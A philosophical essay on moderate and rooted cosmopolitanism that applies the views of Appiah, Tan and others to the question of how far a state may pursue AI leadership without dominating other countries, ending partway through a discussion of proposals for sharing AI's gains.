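# Moderate and rooted cosmopolitanism on AI leadership without domination

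## What moderate cosmopolitans believe and why AI leadership tests it

Moderate cosmopolitanism is the view that people have duties to all human beings and also special duties to their compatriots. Philosophers have developed it mostly with foreign aid, trade and war in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the further question of whether a state that values all human beings may try to lead the world in AI, and how far it may go.

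Moderate cosmopolitans judge a state's pursuit of AI leadership largely by what the state wants the lead for. One government may want its firms to build the best medical software and its citizens to share in the profits. Another may want to be able to dictate terms to every other government. Both could call their aim "AI leadership", and in the early years both would buy the same chips and hire the same engineers. A moderate cosmopolitan can easily accept the first aim and reject the second. But a state that starts out with the first aim might still gain the power to dictate terms to others.

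### Strict and moderate cosmopolitanism

The Cynics of ancient Greece coined the word "cosmopolitan", meaning "citizen of the cosmos", in the fourth century BC. As Appiah's *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) explains, they meant it as a paradox, because a citizen belonged to a particular city and owed it loyalty, and nobody belonged to the universe in that way. Diogenes, the best-known Cynic, apparently used the phrase to deny that he owed any special service to his home town of Sinope.

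Philosophers have since attached the word to many positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), their common core is the idea that all human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. Some writers have political institutions in mind, others a world market or a shared culture. The most common version, moral cosmopolitanism, is the view that every human being has a claim to moral concern, whatever their citizenship. Moral cosmopolitans accept a duty to help starving foreigners, for instance, or at least to respect foreigners' basic rights.

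Moral cosmopolitans disagree about how much duty people still have to their own country. The classic example is the Stoics, who took up the Cynics' idea in the third century BC and thought that a good person must serve other human beings as well as possible. Nobody can serve everyone equally well, so each person has to choose where to serve. The best choice might be politics at home or teaching or advising in a foreign city, and a cosmopolitan, on this account, at least considers moving.

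Two people could both consider it and reason differently. A strict cosmopolitan sees no stronger reason to serve compatriots than to serve a group of people abroad. A moderate cosmopolitan treats the fact that they are compatriots as an extra reason to stay, which other reasons may outweigh. Suppose a doctor can treat 100 patients at home or 120 equally sick patients abroad. A strict cosmopolitan would go. A moderate who gives each compatriot one and a half times the weight of a foreigner would reckon 150 against 120 and stay, but would go if there were 200 patients abroad. (Moderates need not think in multipliers, and many would not. The numbers only show how a preference for compatriots can be real and still lose.)

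The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Peter Singer, Onora O'Neill and Martha Nussbaum as strict cosmopolitans, who hold that the duty to give aid is no stronger when the person in need is a compatriot. Some strict cosmopolitans still allow people to concentrate their help at home. Appiah's *The Ethics of Identity* (2005) quotes and criticises a passage in which Nussbaum approves of extra concern for the local mainly because she thinks it is the only sensible way to do good. By the same reasoning, a strict cosmopolitan could support a national lead in AI if it were the best available way to benefit humanity. Strict and moderate cosmopolitans therefore don't divide neatly into opponents and supporters of AI leadership, though moderates have an additional reason to support it because they think the benefit to compatriots counts in its own right.

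One argument for giving compatriots more weight is reciprocity, since people receive benefits from their fellow citizens and owe benefits in return. Strict cosmopolitans answer that the state provides most of these benefits, and that citizens owe it cooperation and obedience, which is different from giving more to local charities than to foreign ones. In a contractarian version of the argument, citizens implicitly agree to benefit one another because they all need a working civil society. Strict cosmopolitans again reply that cooperation would be enough. David Miller, a British political philosopher, appeals instead to what he calls relational facts. Nobody can be a friend without having the obligations of friendship, and fellow citizenship may be similar, though that depends on how closely it resembles friendship. A Kantian argument starts from universal premises. Justice requires democratic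 states, and democratic states need citizens with a special commitment to them, so anyone who wants justice everywhere has to accept that commitment.

These arguments all concern what citizens owe to one another or to their state. None of them alone gives a state a reason to hold power over foreigners. A government that cited them to justify controlling other countries would also need to assume something further, most likely that its citizens cannot be safe otherwise, which is an empirical claim that might be false.

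Moderate cosmopolitanism also has a history of suiting the powerful. Cicero and Seneca were moderates because they acknowledged obligations both to Rome and to the cosmos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the empire made this position very easy for many Romans, since it let them equate Rome with the world community. A government that equated its own success in AI with humanity's success would be reasoning the same way.

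### Cosmopolitans and the world state

Most cosmopolitans have never wanted a world government, though critics often assume that they must. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of the French Revolution, was one of the few exceptions. He proposed to abolish all existing states and put every individual under a single republic. Scheffler (2008) writes in *Cosmopolitanism, justice & institutions* that almost nobody now advocates a global state of that kind. Immanuel Kant, the most influential of the Enlightenment cosmopolitans, proposed a voluntary league of states without coercive military powers, because such powers would violate the members' internal sovereignty.

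Moderates have positive reasons to keep separate states. Appiah argues that people live better in political communities smaller than humanity as a whole, and that cosmopolitans should endorse other people's right to live in democratic states of their own. In an interview with Yates (2009), *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism*, he did not commit cosmopolitans to any particular political form, only to the thought that it would be a mistake to channel everybody into one kind of political life.

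John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, gave a further reason to oppose a world state. It could easily turn despotic, and no competing power would remain to break its hold. A state whose AI allowed it to overrule every other government would also face no competing power. It would answer, at best, to its own citizens, whereas a democratic world state would at least give all its subjects a vote. Anyone who opposes a world state on Rawls's and Appiah's grounds therefore has at least as much reason to oppose one country's unchecked supremacy, though the two were writing about world government and did not draw this conclusion.

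### Appiah, Tan, Scheffler and the word "rooted"

Three philosophers have done much to shape the moderate position. Kwame Anthony Appiah defends what he calls partial cosmopolitanism, in which people care about everyone and still favour their own. In *Justice without Borders* (2004), Kok-Chor Tan argues that global justice sets limits on patriotism without denying that patriotism has a worth of its own. Samuel Scheffler accepts a duty to aid all human beings but insists that people also have special duties to their compatriots.

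Moderate cosmopolitans do not form a school. Scheffler's *Conceptions of Cosmopolitanism*, first published in 1999, separates cosmopolitanism about justice from cosmopolitanism about culture, and nine years later he still said that the word did not yet name a determinate political philosophy. Moderates differ over why compatriots have special claims and how to balance those claims against everyone else's, so there may be several moderate cosmopolitan positions on AI.

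Appiah did not invent the phrase "rooted cosmopolitanism", though readers often credit him with it. The political theorist Mitchell Cohen's essay *Rooted Cosmopolitanism* appeared in the American magazine Dissent in 1992, in response to the revival of nationalism after the fall of communism and the bloody break-up of Yugoslavia. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman gave the same title to a 1994 article in the journal *Ethics*. Appiah joined the debate in 1996 with *Cosmopolitan Patriots*, a reply to Nussbaum, and called a chapter of his 2005 book "Rooted Cosmopolitanism". He made the phrase popular, as Canadian Literature's *Rooted Cosmopolitanism* notes in correcting a later volume that had traced it to him.

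*Rooted Cosmopolitanism*, edited by Kymlicka and Walker, uses "rooted" to emphasise that attachment to a place or community helps to motivate concern for distant strangers. For Appiah, local loyalties also have value of their own. If local attachments are valuable because they lead people to care about strangers, then a state whose national AI programme favours its own citizens in sharing the gains has to show that strangers benefit in the end. On Appiah's view the state need not show this, though it must still respect the strangers' rights.

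### Leadership, advantage and decisive strategic advantage

A state holds AI leadership, or is the leading state, when its firms and agencies have the most capable AI and the most computing power to run it.

One might object that companies, not the state, hold the American lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, offers three replies. The government can buy the companies' capabilities, and it has awarded military contracts to several of them. It may become more closely involved with the companies in future. And foreign governments may assume close ties even where few exist.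 After DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, for example, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Still, a state that cannot direct its firms has a weaker kind of lead than one that can, and a different responsibility for how they use it.

An advantage is a lead in wealth or capability, and it may or may not bring control over others. A country with better hospitals than its neighbours has an advantage over them, but this gives it no say in their affairs. If it also makes the only software their hospitals run on, it may have some control over them too.

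A decisive strategic advantage goes much further. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Some writers expect that a country would gain this advantage if it alone had AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, perhaps because the AI would let it neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents. Patell and Guest doubt this, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and several demanding technical conditions would all have to hold at once. Their objection seems strong when the rival has nuclear weapons, but it offers much less reassurance to a small country with no deterrent. A leading state could dominate that country, in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense of holding power over its choices even without using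 it, long before it could overrule another great power.

### Why AI is a hard case

When a government sets its aid budget, it decides how much to spend on foreigners rather than its own citizens. If it gives too little one year, it can give more the next, and the foreigners are no less able to complain in the meantime. Trade partners can usually bargain, find other partners or retaliate. Even in war, where the stakes are far higher, moral philosophers have normally assumed that several states will survive with some power to resist. In such cases, a moderate cosmopolitan can work out how much favouritism is permissible without worrying that it will permanently change who holds power.

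AI may remove that assurance, because a lead in AI may compound. If better models help to build their successors, a state that is slightly ahead can improve its models faster than its rivals can and pull further ahead. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google's AI chief Demis Hassabis, set out the extreme version of this reasoning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*: once a model can write all the code for the next one, progress at the frontier becomes so steep that nobody ever catches up. Compounding can matter without going that far. Patell and Guest say only that a small initial lead might grow into a much larger one, and they allow that rivals could expect to catch up later or to find strategic advantages elsewhere.

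Even so, the mere possibility that an AI lead will compound complicates the moderate's position. Suppose a state spends public money on computing power for its own researchers and offers none to foreigners. As a decision about one year's budget, this looks like ordinary national partiality, which gives the interests of compatriots more weight or priority than those of foreigners. But if the lead compounds, the same decision may help determine whether foreigners can still refuse the state anything in ten years. Nobody can be sure in advance whether it will, so moderates have to say how much risk of a permanent imbalance a state may run for its citizens' benefit, a question that older debates about aid gave them little reason to ask.

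The other difficulty is that a state with a large enough lead in AI might escape the checks that restrain powerful states. The Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025) describes the international order of the past 80 years as one that states built around sovereignty and self-determination. In practice, those principles have relied partly on weaker states' ability to find allies, bargain and make interference difficult, which the leading state might be able to ignore. Formal limits are also weak. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Foreigners might then prosper and the leading state might treat them well, but they would have no way to make it continue. A doctrine concerned only with how much help foreigners receive would provide no grounds for objecting to this.

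The prospect of a decisive advantage can do harm even if no state ever gains one. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect one might start a preventive war, and might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to protect their survival. The leading state's citizens would be among the victims, so even a government that cares only about compatriots has some reason to limit its ambitions. A moderate cosmopolitan must also count the foreigners who would die.

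### Applying the older texts

Appiah, Tan and Scheffler published their main works on these matters between the mid-1990s and 2008, before any government had to decide what to do with a lead in advanced AI. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Appiah (2025) asks whether AI will stretch people's minds or stunt them, which is a question about human skills rather than relations between states. Tan appears to have published nothing on AI.

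Other writers have applied global ethics to AI with different concerns. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, uses the capabilities approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. It examines the harm that AI and its supply chain cause in low- and middle-income countries, including damage from mining. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *The case for global governance of AI*, argues on moral grounds that cross-border risks call for a global approach. Both papers are relevant to what a leading state owes others, but they focus on harms and rules, and leave open the moderate's question of how far a state may favour its own people.

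Appiah came nearest to the question of supremacy in his 2009 interview with Yates, who suggested that cosmopolitanism had historically accompanied empire and asked whether Appiah's version depended on American power. Appiah replied that if the European Union, the United Nations or China came to play a larger role, there would still be strong pressure to keep something like the present liberal institutions, because people would need them to trade, travel and have peace. That is reasonable as long as the great powers need one another. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's cooperation to get what it wanted, and that pressure would then disappear. Most verdicts on AI attributed to Appiah, Tan or Scheffler are inferred from principles they stated for other purposes, so it is worth asking whether each principle also assumes that states need one another.

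## Appiah on loyalty to country and duties to strangers

Kwame Anthony Appiah bases his defence of national loyalty on personal relationships and turns to the state only later. His chapter "Rooted Cosmopolitanism", in *The Ethics of Identity*, begins with advice from his father, which McCall (2011) summarises in *Appiah, Kwame Anthony*: wherever his children chose to live, they should leave the place better than they found it. Joe Appiah, a leader of Ghana's independence movement, called himself an African patriot. Appiah (2019) recalls in *The Importance of Elsewhere* that his father also told his children to remember that they were citizens of the world, and saw no inconsistency in this. In the chapter, Appiah tries to show that patriotism and world citizenship are consistent.

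### Moral and ethical obligations

Appiah first separates two kinds of duty that people usually describe in the same words. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he uses "morality" for what people owe to others and "ethics" for what kind of life it is good to lead. He then borrows the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" and "thick" relations. Moral obligations hold between any two people, including strangers, whose relation is thin because they share only their humanity. Ethical obligations come with thick relations, such as those between relatives, friends or members of a community with a common past, and they tend to become more demanding as the relation thickens.

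People either pass or fail a moral test such as not killing, but they can meet an ethical obligation to different degrees, as when someone is an excellent, fair or poor son. Moral requirements also hold when everybody ignores them, so genocide is no less wrong when most of a society takes part. Ethical obligations depend on people caring about them. Appiah explains that in the Akan region of Ghana, one word covers both siblings and maternal cousins, and people feel strongly obliged to those cousins. If family customs changed and nobody felt that way any more, the obligation would lapse. This does not make ethical obligations optional, since few people choose their parents or their country.

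Appiah argues that partiality is justified because relationships are an important good for human beings, and many of them cannot exist without it. He regards this as the simplest and most powerful justification. Friends treat their friendship as a reason to do things for each other that they would not do for a stranger. A person who gave time and affection impartially might do a great deal of good but would have no friends.

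Appiah thinks a state should show equal concern for its citizens, but a citizen need not show equal concern for everyone, just as a referee has to be impartial but a boxer's wife does not. He thinks people who call favouritism wrong because everyone is morally equal are confusing an ideal for governments with a rule for individuals. In 2019 he gave the example of his nephews and nieces. It would be wrong of him, he wrote, not to favour them with his attention and money, but it does not follow that he should try to shape the world to the disadvantage of other people's nephews and nieces.

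### From friends to nations and states

Appiah admits that friendship is a poor model for loyalty to a country of 300 million people. He says that defending partiality is necessary for defending national loyalty, but far from sufficient. National partiality, he writes, may be "thicker than water, but it is thinner than blood". Friends know each other, while a nation consists mostly of strangers who have learned from schools, newspapers and novels to think of one another as fellow members.

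Nationalists often complain that cosmopolitans put an abstract category, humanity, ahead of the people close to them. Appiah observes that the complaint applies to nationalism too. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example from the Second World War, loyalty to France was the abstract demand on a student who had to choose between fighting to free the country and staying with his mother, who had already lost her other son to the Nazis.

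Appiah moves from friends to countries by treating the nation and the state separately. He loosely defines a nation as an imagined community of traditions or ancestry that seeks political expression and is too large for all its members to meet. He says nations matter because people care about them, which is also why football and opera matter. People build their lives partly around identities they share with strangers, and they feel proud or ashamed of what those strangers do. In his view, others ought to take account of such attachments even when they cannot give way to them.

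Appiah argues that states matter and that fellow citizenship is not morally arbitrary, even where people have little positive feeling for the state, as in many postcolonial countries. A state regulates people's lives by coercion, which always requires moral justification. It is necessary for many human purposes and has great potential for abuse. Fellow citizens live under one political order, and they debate and decide most questions of public right and wrong within it.

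The argument about nations seems sound but establishes little. A football club can matter enormously to its supporters without being entitled to win. The argument about states is weightier, because coercion is serious, but it mainly explains why a state must justify itself to its citizens and give them a say. It is less clear why shared coercion should lead citizens to favour one another when distributing, say, vaccines. States also coerce foreigners, most obviously at their borders. Appiah is nevertheless firm about the conclusion. In *The Cosmopolitan Impulse in an Entangled World*, an interview with White (2019), he said that people ought to care more about how members of their own political community are doing than about people at random, though they should not harm people elsewhere.

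### The dispute with Nussbaum

The chapter is partly a reply to Martha Nussbaum, who argued in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994) that people's primary allegiance should be to the community of all human beings. She still allowed people to give special care to those around them, because politics, like child care, goes badly when everyone feels equally responsible for everyone. Most parents do not think their own children are morally more important than others, but children on the whole do better if each parent concentrates on a few. She thought this universal justification for local concern was the most compelling one.

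She also feared that national loyalty would undermine the values that hold a nation together. If Americans may use a morally arbitrary border to choose whom they treat as fellows, it is hard to argue on principle that they should unite across race or class. She asked why people from China should become fellows the minute they live in the United States, and not before.

Appiah answers that the accident of birth doesn't settle whether people owe loyalty to their country, because they acquire their families and deepest commitments by accident too. His account of the state also suggests an answer to the question about China. Migrants become fellow citizens when they begin to share a political order with the people already there, and this makes a real difference to their relationship.

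Appiah mainly objects to the idea that local concern is only an efficient way to do good. He compares Nussbaum's words with those of Giuseppe Mazzini, the nineteenth-century Italian nationalist who called the country the fulcrum of a lever for the common good, and finds that both treat local loyalty as an instrument for universal goals. Appiah argues that loyalty like his father's to Ghana could not be an impartial calculation about how best to improve the world, and that many such relationships would not exist without a feeling of special obligation.

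Nussbaum later accepted much of this. In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) withdrew her earlier, tentative claims that duties to humanity always take precedence and that particular obligations derive from universal ones. Further thought about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius had persuaded her that most people's lives would be empty of meaning without particular attachments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of her as a strict cosmopolitan therefore fits her 1994 essay better than her later work. In *Is There Such a Thing as an Ethics of Cosmopolitanism?*, an extract from her 2019 book, she calls attachments to family, friends and one's own republic valuable in themselves, and faults the Stoics for justifying them on grounds of efficiency.

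Appiah's view also shifted a little. In *The Importance of Elsewhere*, he quotes with approval Nussbaum's remark that attending to one's own is the only sensible way to do good, a remark he had criticised 14 years earlier, in 2005. The two positions are consistent, because in 2005 he rejected only the idea that efficiency is the whole justification for attending to one's own.

Little of the dispute now remains, and what remains affects the limits of AI leadership less than one might expect. By 2008 Nussbaum was arguing that a decent world culture should protect the sovereignty of liberal and democratic states, because people need a voice in the institutions that shape their lives. Appiah defends other people's right to live in democratic states of their own. It would be wrong under either account for a leading state to take away another democracy's power to govern itself.

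### When moral and ethical obligations conflict

Appiah says that moral obligations must discipline ethical ones, but he does not mean that they always come first. He attributes that rule to advocates of moderate patriotism, who hold that special obligations are fine once people have met the demands of morality. The position is associated with the philosopher Stephen Nathanson.

His counterexample is an architect who has worked on a design for years and hears of a competition the design would certainly win. To deliver the model before the deadline, the architect has to break a lunch date and drive over the speed limit. Keeping promises is a moral obligation and winning the competition is a personal project, so under the strict rule the architect must go to lunch. Appiah thinks only a very unattractive moralist would automatically condemn the decision to race across town.

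Appiah grants that the rule contains some truth, because serious moral concerns rule out certain ethical obligations. Smaller moral concerns can give way to ethical obligations. For example, a government might postpone a promised research exchange with a foreign university because its own laboratory urgently needed the staff. But it could not test a dangerous system on foreigners without their consent, however much its citizens stood to gain. Appiah offers no formula for the many cases in between, and he cites Aristotle's warning that claims in ethics are true only for the most part.

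He also notices that a kindness can become a moral responsibility if someone does it routinely and other people reasonably come to depend on it. This applies to AI too, though he did not draw that implication. Suppose a leading state gives foreign hospitals free use of its diagnostic models for ten years, and the hospitals let their older methods lapse. The state may have had no duty to make the offer, but it now has some duty not to withdraw the models overnight.

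### Basic entitlements and fair shares

In the last chapter of *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), Appiah asks how much help people owe strangers. He argues that every human being has certain basic entitlements. People need health, food, shelter and education, and they should have options such as sharing ideas and helping to manage their own societies.

Appiah develops his account against Peter Singer and Peter Unger, two philosophers he calls "Shallow Pond" theorists. They argue that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. They conclude that the rich, who can save distant children at a similarly modest cost, should keep giving until they have little left beyond what a decent life requires.

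A critical review of the book, published by the Hoover Institution, lists several limits Appiah sets on this demand. States remain the providers of basic entitlements, and people have a special responsibility for the life and justice of their own state. Each person owes only a fair share of the help that others need, and nobody has to derail their life because others fail to give theirs. What people owe to the distant poor cannot override their concern for family, friends and country. Appiah also defends going to the opera when the ticket money could save children, because a good life contains valuable things besides saving lives.

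If three equally rich countries could end a famine for $30 billion and two of them paid nothing, the third would still owe only its fair share of $10 billion on Appiah's account. By Singer's reasoning, it would owe more, perhaps the whole sum, if it could pay without giving up anything comparably important.

The Hoover review dismisses these limits as "alibis piled atop excuses". This is unfair on one point, because the third country cannot use the others' failure as a reason to pay nothing. But the reviewer is right that Appiah, as he admits, is weak on how large the shares are, and a government free to calculate its own share is likely to choose a small one.

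Fair shares also make sense only for burdens that several parties can divide, such as the cost of famine relief. The duty not to harm people cannot be divided this way, so if a rival uses AI to spy on a small country's politicians, the leading state gains no permission to do the same. If only one state could supply the model that a poor country's hospitals needed, its fair share would be unclear and might be the whole burden.

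### What follows for a leading state

Appiah's principles suggest that a country may pursue its ambitions in AI without having to justify them as good for everyone. A government may fund AI research because its citizens would enjoy the benefits, or even because they would be proud to live in the country that does it best, though it must still justify the taxes to its own public. But pride is a modest reason, and a government could hardly cite it to override anyone's rights. As Appiah told Yates, a Methodist may care more about Methodists but may not deny anyone else liberty or rights.

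Other peoples' right to live in self-governing states sets the firmest limit. The right belongs to people rather than governments, so a dictator could hardly invoke it for himself. But a leading state that dictated terms to his subjects would also deny them self-government.

Appiah also contrasts decree with conversation. A legitimate state can order everyone to drive on the right, and its citizens have ways to contest the order. Between states, he writes, "we cannot rely upon decrees and injunctions", and must listen and talk instead. The better reading of "cannot" is that a decree needs a legitimate political order in which the people subject to it can contest it. Appiah draws the contrast with legitimate states in particular, and he told Yates that wanting to settle things by coercion in the short run is incompatible with cosmopolitanism. On this reading, his reason for conversation would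 hold even if the balance of power changed. If he meant only that no world authority exists to enforce a decree, a state with a decisive strategic advantage could enforce one itself, and his reason would no longer apply.

Appiah's comparison with a referee supports the same conclusion. A government is like a referee among its own citizens, but abroad it is one contestant among many, which is why it may favour its own side. A state that could overrule all the others would be a contestant with a referee's powers, so it could no longer defend favouring its own side by saying that it was only one contestant among many.

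Conversation is compatible with binding rules. Appiah told White that problems such as global warming require supranational ways to settle disputes, and that countries that accept treaty obligations gain the power to do things they could not do alone. A leading state could therefore agree to limits on its own AI and ask others to do the same.

He also thinks that conversation must sometimes stop. Cosmopolitans should try to prevent genocide, by force if they have the resources and by sanctions if they do not. But he asks whether an intervention will actually make things better, and cites Iraq, where life had been terrible since the American invasion. This caution counts against using his view to argue for supremacy, as a government might, on the grounds that an unchallengeable state could prevent every atrocity.

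### Is the view too indefinite?

According to the Hoover review, the book doesn't make clear what rooted cosmopolitans are supposed to do other than talk to people. The same complaint applies to AI. Suppose a leading state withholds its best models from other countries for two years so that its own firms can establish themselves, and a poorer country asks to license them now for its hospitals. Loyalty to compatriots favours the delay, and the foreign patients' entitlement to health counts against it. Two people could accept everything Appiah has written and still disagree about what the state should do.

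Appiah responds that few moral theories provide anything like an algorithm, and that the ones that do, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, often have preposterous consequences. That may be true, but anyone defending a vague theory could give the same response.

A better reply uses Appiah's distinction between obligations that people fulfil by degrees and tests that they pass or fail. The two-year delay is a matter of degree. Now suppose the leading state offers the models at once, but only if the poorer country submits its health laws for approval before passing them. We can see what is wrong with this offer without knowing how to weigh compatriots against foreigners. The leading state would be replacing another people's self-government with its own decrees, and a lower price for the models would not make that acceptable. Most of what worries people about AI supremacy is closer to the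 second case, so Appiah's view is clearest where the stakes are highest.

The reply works only for power that a state uses. Appiah writes about how states should treat one another, and he says little about whether it is wrong for a state merely to be able to impose such terms, even if it never does. The two-year delay also remains unsettled, because judging it requires knowing the leading state's fair share of help. That share depends partly on whether the state acquired its wealth and computing power under fair rules.

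## Tan on favouring compatriots within a just world order

Kok-Chor Tan thinks that how much a country may favour its own people depends on whether the rules between countries are fair. In *Justice without Borders*, he defends global egalitarianism, the view that justice requires limiting inequality among all the people of the world, not only relieving poverty. He also wants to show that a global egalitarian can be a sincere patriot, though critics of cosmopolitanism have often assumed that people must choose between the two.

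### Two reconciliations that Tan rejects

Some cosmopolitans accept patriotism only as a means to cosmopolitan goals, a position Appiah criticised in Nussbaum's early work. Tan calls this view reductionist and objects, much as Appiah did, that it misses the worth patriots see in their country.

Other cosmopolitans instead revise their idea of justice. They say it never required equal concern for everyone in the world, so patriotism conflicts with it much less. Tan thinks this gives up too much, because concern about global inequality draws many people to cosmopolitanism. In a later exchange with the philosopher Laura Valentini, Tan (2014) described the choice between sufficiency and equality as the fundamental challenge in the debate. Defenders of sufficiency want everyone to have enough, while egalitarians also object to some of the inequality that remains once everyone has enough.

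Tan accepts both global equality and the independent value of patriotism, but holds that justice limits how far people may favour their compatriots. In the book's concluding chapter, Tan (2004) appeals to the ordinary relationship between justice and personal pursuits. Parents, for example, may pay for their daughter's piano lessons without paying for the neighbours' children, but they may not use money they owe in tax. This limit does not mean that parents should love their children for the sake of justice.

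Tan (2006) argues in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* that a general principle can constrain a special duty without being its source. For example, friends owe each other loyalty because of the friendship itself, but we call it cronyism when an official gives a friend a public job out of loyalty.

### What a country has to share

Citizens who want to share their wealth with one another first have to know how much of it is theirs. According to Tan, that depends on what they owe to non-citizens, so the duties of citizenship can't determine it. He gives the example of a well-organised criminal gang, whose members may have special duties to one another but still have a duty to respect other people's property.

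Tan's view implies that a country may spend its fair share of the gains from AI on its own hospitals, pensions or laboratories. If it holds more than its fair share, its citizens' needs do not entitle it to the excess, however strong those citizens' claims on one another are. A very large gain from AI could therefore be unjust even if it gave the country no control over anyone.

Tan adds that the group within which people favour one another may itself be unjust. He criticises men-only business associations, partly because they exclude women and partly because they let people who already have an advantage add to it. Rich states that shared their best models and chips only with each other might resemble such an association, particularly if they owed their lead to unfair rules. Their generosity to one another would not justify the arrangement.

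Patriots might lose little by accepting these limits. Tan (2005), in *Boundary making and equal concern*, argues that three goals of liberal nationalism do not require partiality that conflicts with global equality: individual autonomy and cultural identity, deliberative democracy, and social justice at home. This seems plausible for AI. A country can train models in its own language, debate its own AI laws and divide its gains fairly among its citizens without having an outsized share of the world's gains. But a nationalist who wants the country to be richer than all the others would have to give up that ambition, or pursue it only as far as fair rules allowed.

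### When inequality becomes unjust

Tan's account of fair rules begins with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off than others because of bad luck, though they may have to live with the results of their choices. In *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, Tan (2011) applies this view only to institutions, by which he means laws, economic practices and settled social norms. Being born on the poorer side of the Rio Grande is a natural fact, not an injustice. It becomes a social disadvantage because states enforce borders, own the resources inside them, and uphold rules on trade and patents.

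Critics have said that luck egalitarians would have to share the Earth's wealth with any poorer aliens we discovered. Tan replies that we might have to rescue aliens in desperate need, but we would not owe them equality as long as we shared no rules with them. They would have a claim to equality if an intergalactic order forbade them to use the Earth's resources or redirect the sun's energy.

By the same reasoning, if two countries had no dealings with each other and lived under no common rules, one could become ten times as rich as the other through AI without the distribution being unjust. The actual AI industry is different, because patents and copyright restrict what foreign firms may copy, export rules determine who can buy advanced chips, and visas determine where engineers can work. These rules help turn facts such as a person's birthplace into differences in income.

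The American philosopher Thomas Nagel would accept that such rules affect foreigners but deny that they create a duty to limit inequality. In Tan's account of the argument, citizens may demand a justification for unequal laws because the state makes those laws in their name and asks citizens to uphold them. The state merely enforces its immigration laws against foreigners, so they may complain if the laws violate their basic human rights but not because they end up with less.

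Tan answers with an example in which an upstream community stretches a net across a river to catch more fish. Enough fish slip through for the people downstream to meet their basic needs, but they now have to work extra hours for the same catch. Tan thinks the people downstream obviously have standing to ask why they should accept the net. On Nagel's view they don't, since the net violates none of their basic rights and nobody put it there in their name.

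The story makes a persuasive case that a justification is needed, but it doesn't show that only equality could provide one. The upstream community might satisfy its neighbours by paying for the extra hours, even if it remained much richer. To argue from the river story to global equality, Tan has to assume that equal shares are the starting point and that any departure from them needs a defence. He says only that this starting point is as plausible as its opposite, so his argument depends heavily on which side bears the burden of proof.

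Tan also grants that foreigners have little ground for complaint when a policy favours citizens but leaves foreigners no worse off. This would normally be the case if a state gave an AI tutor only to its own schools. But the state would owe foreigners a justification if it subsidised AI services that destroyed a poorer country's main export industry.

### A worked example

Two countries with equal populations start with an income of 100 per person. AI raises growth to 15% a year in one, while the other grows at 3%. After ten years, income per person is about 405 (100 × 1.15¹⁰) in the fast country and about 134 (100 × 1.03¹⁰) in the slow one. Everyone in the slow country might be about a third richer than before, but the gap between the two countries has grown from zero to about 270 per person.

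For a defender of a global minimum, what the fast country owes depends on where the minimum is set. Tan notes that Nagel defines it by basic humanitarian needs, and Rawls by what a society requires to support well-ordered institutions. If the minimum were 120, the fast country would owe nothing. If it were 150, the slow country would need about 16 more per person, and the duty would end there whether the fast country had 405 or 4,000. The gap between the countries would matter only indirectly, for example if the fast country's spending raised the price of food until people elsewhere could not afford it.

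Defenders of national responsibility, of whom David Miller is the best known, would ask why the countries diverged. The fast country may have saved more, trained more engineers and accepted the closure of old industries, while the slow one preferred shorter hours and secure jobs. In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, Miller (2005) would let both live with the results, provided everyone's basic rights were secure, the fast country had not exploited the slow one, and both had the opportunity for self-determination and social justice. Under those conditions, the gap alone would not make the fast country owe the slow one anything.

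Tan would ask how much of the gap came from luck working through shared rules. Suppose the countries' own choices account for 90 of the 270, and patents and visa rules account for the other 180 by favouring the country where the leading firms happened to start. An egalitarian might ask the fast country to transfer 90 per person, which would leave incomes of 315 and 224 and a gap of about 90.

Another egalitarian might apply Rawls's difference principle to the whole world. The principle permits inequalities only if the worst-off group does better under them than under any alternative. If looser patents would have produced growth of 12% and 6%, incomes would have reached about 311 and 179. The principle would favour the looser patents, even though the two incomes would total 490 instead of 539. The slow country's rise from 100 to 134 therefore does not show whether the rules harmed it, because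 it might have reached 179 under fairer ones.

Tan endorses neither calculation. He gives a reason why global equality matters but leaves open which principle should put it into practice. A philosopher can reasonably stop there, but this leaves a serious gap for a government. A finance minister who accepted his whole argument would know that the country might owe far more than a global minimum requires, but not whether it owed 10 per person or 100.

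### Proposals for sharing the gains

Existing proposals for sharing AI's benefits reflect different views of what countries owe. In 2024, the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund for AI in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. The fund would accept money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources, and would help countries that lack the means to get resources such as shared computing power. The advisory body said the fund's purpose was to put a floor under the AI divide. A defender of a global minimum could endorse the fund for that reason.

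In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a more ambitious proposal, *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would commit in advance to donating a significant part of their profits if those profits ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output, which is now over a trillion dollars a year. Most companies would find the promise cheap to make because they would never expect to reach the threshold, but the donations could be enormous if one did.

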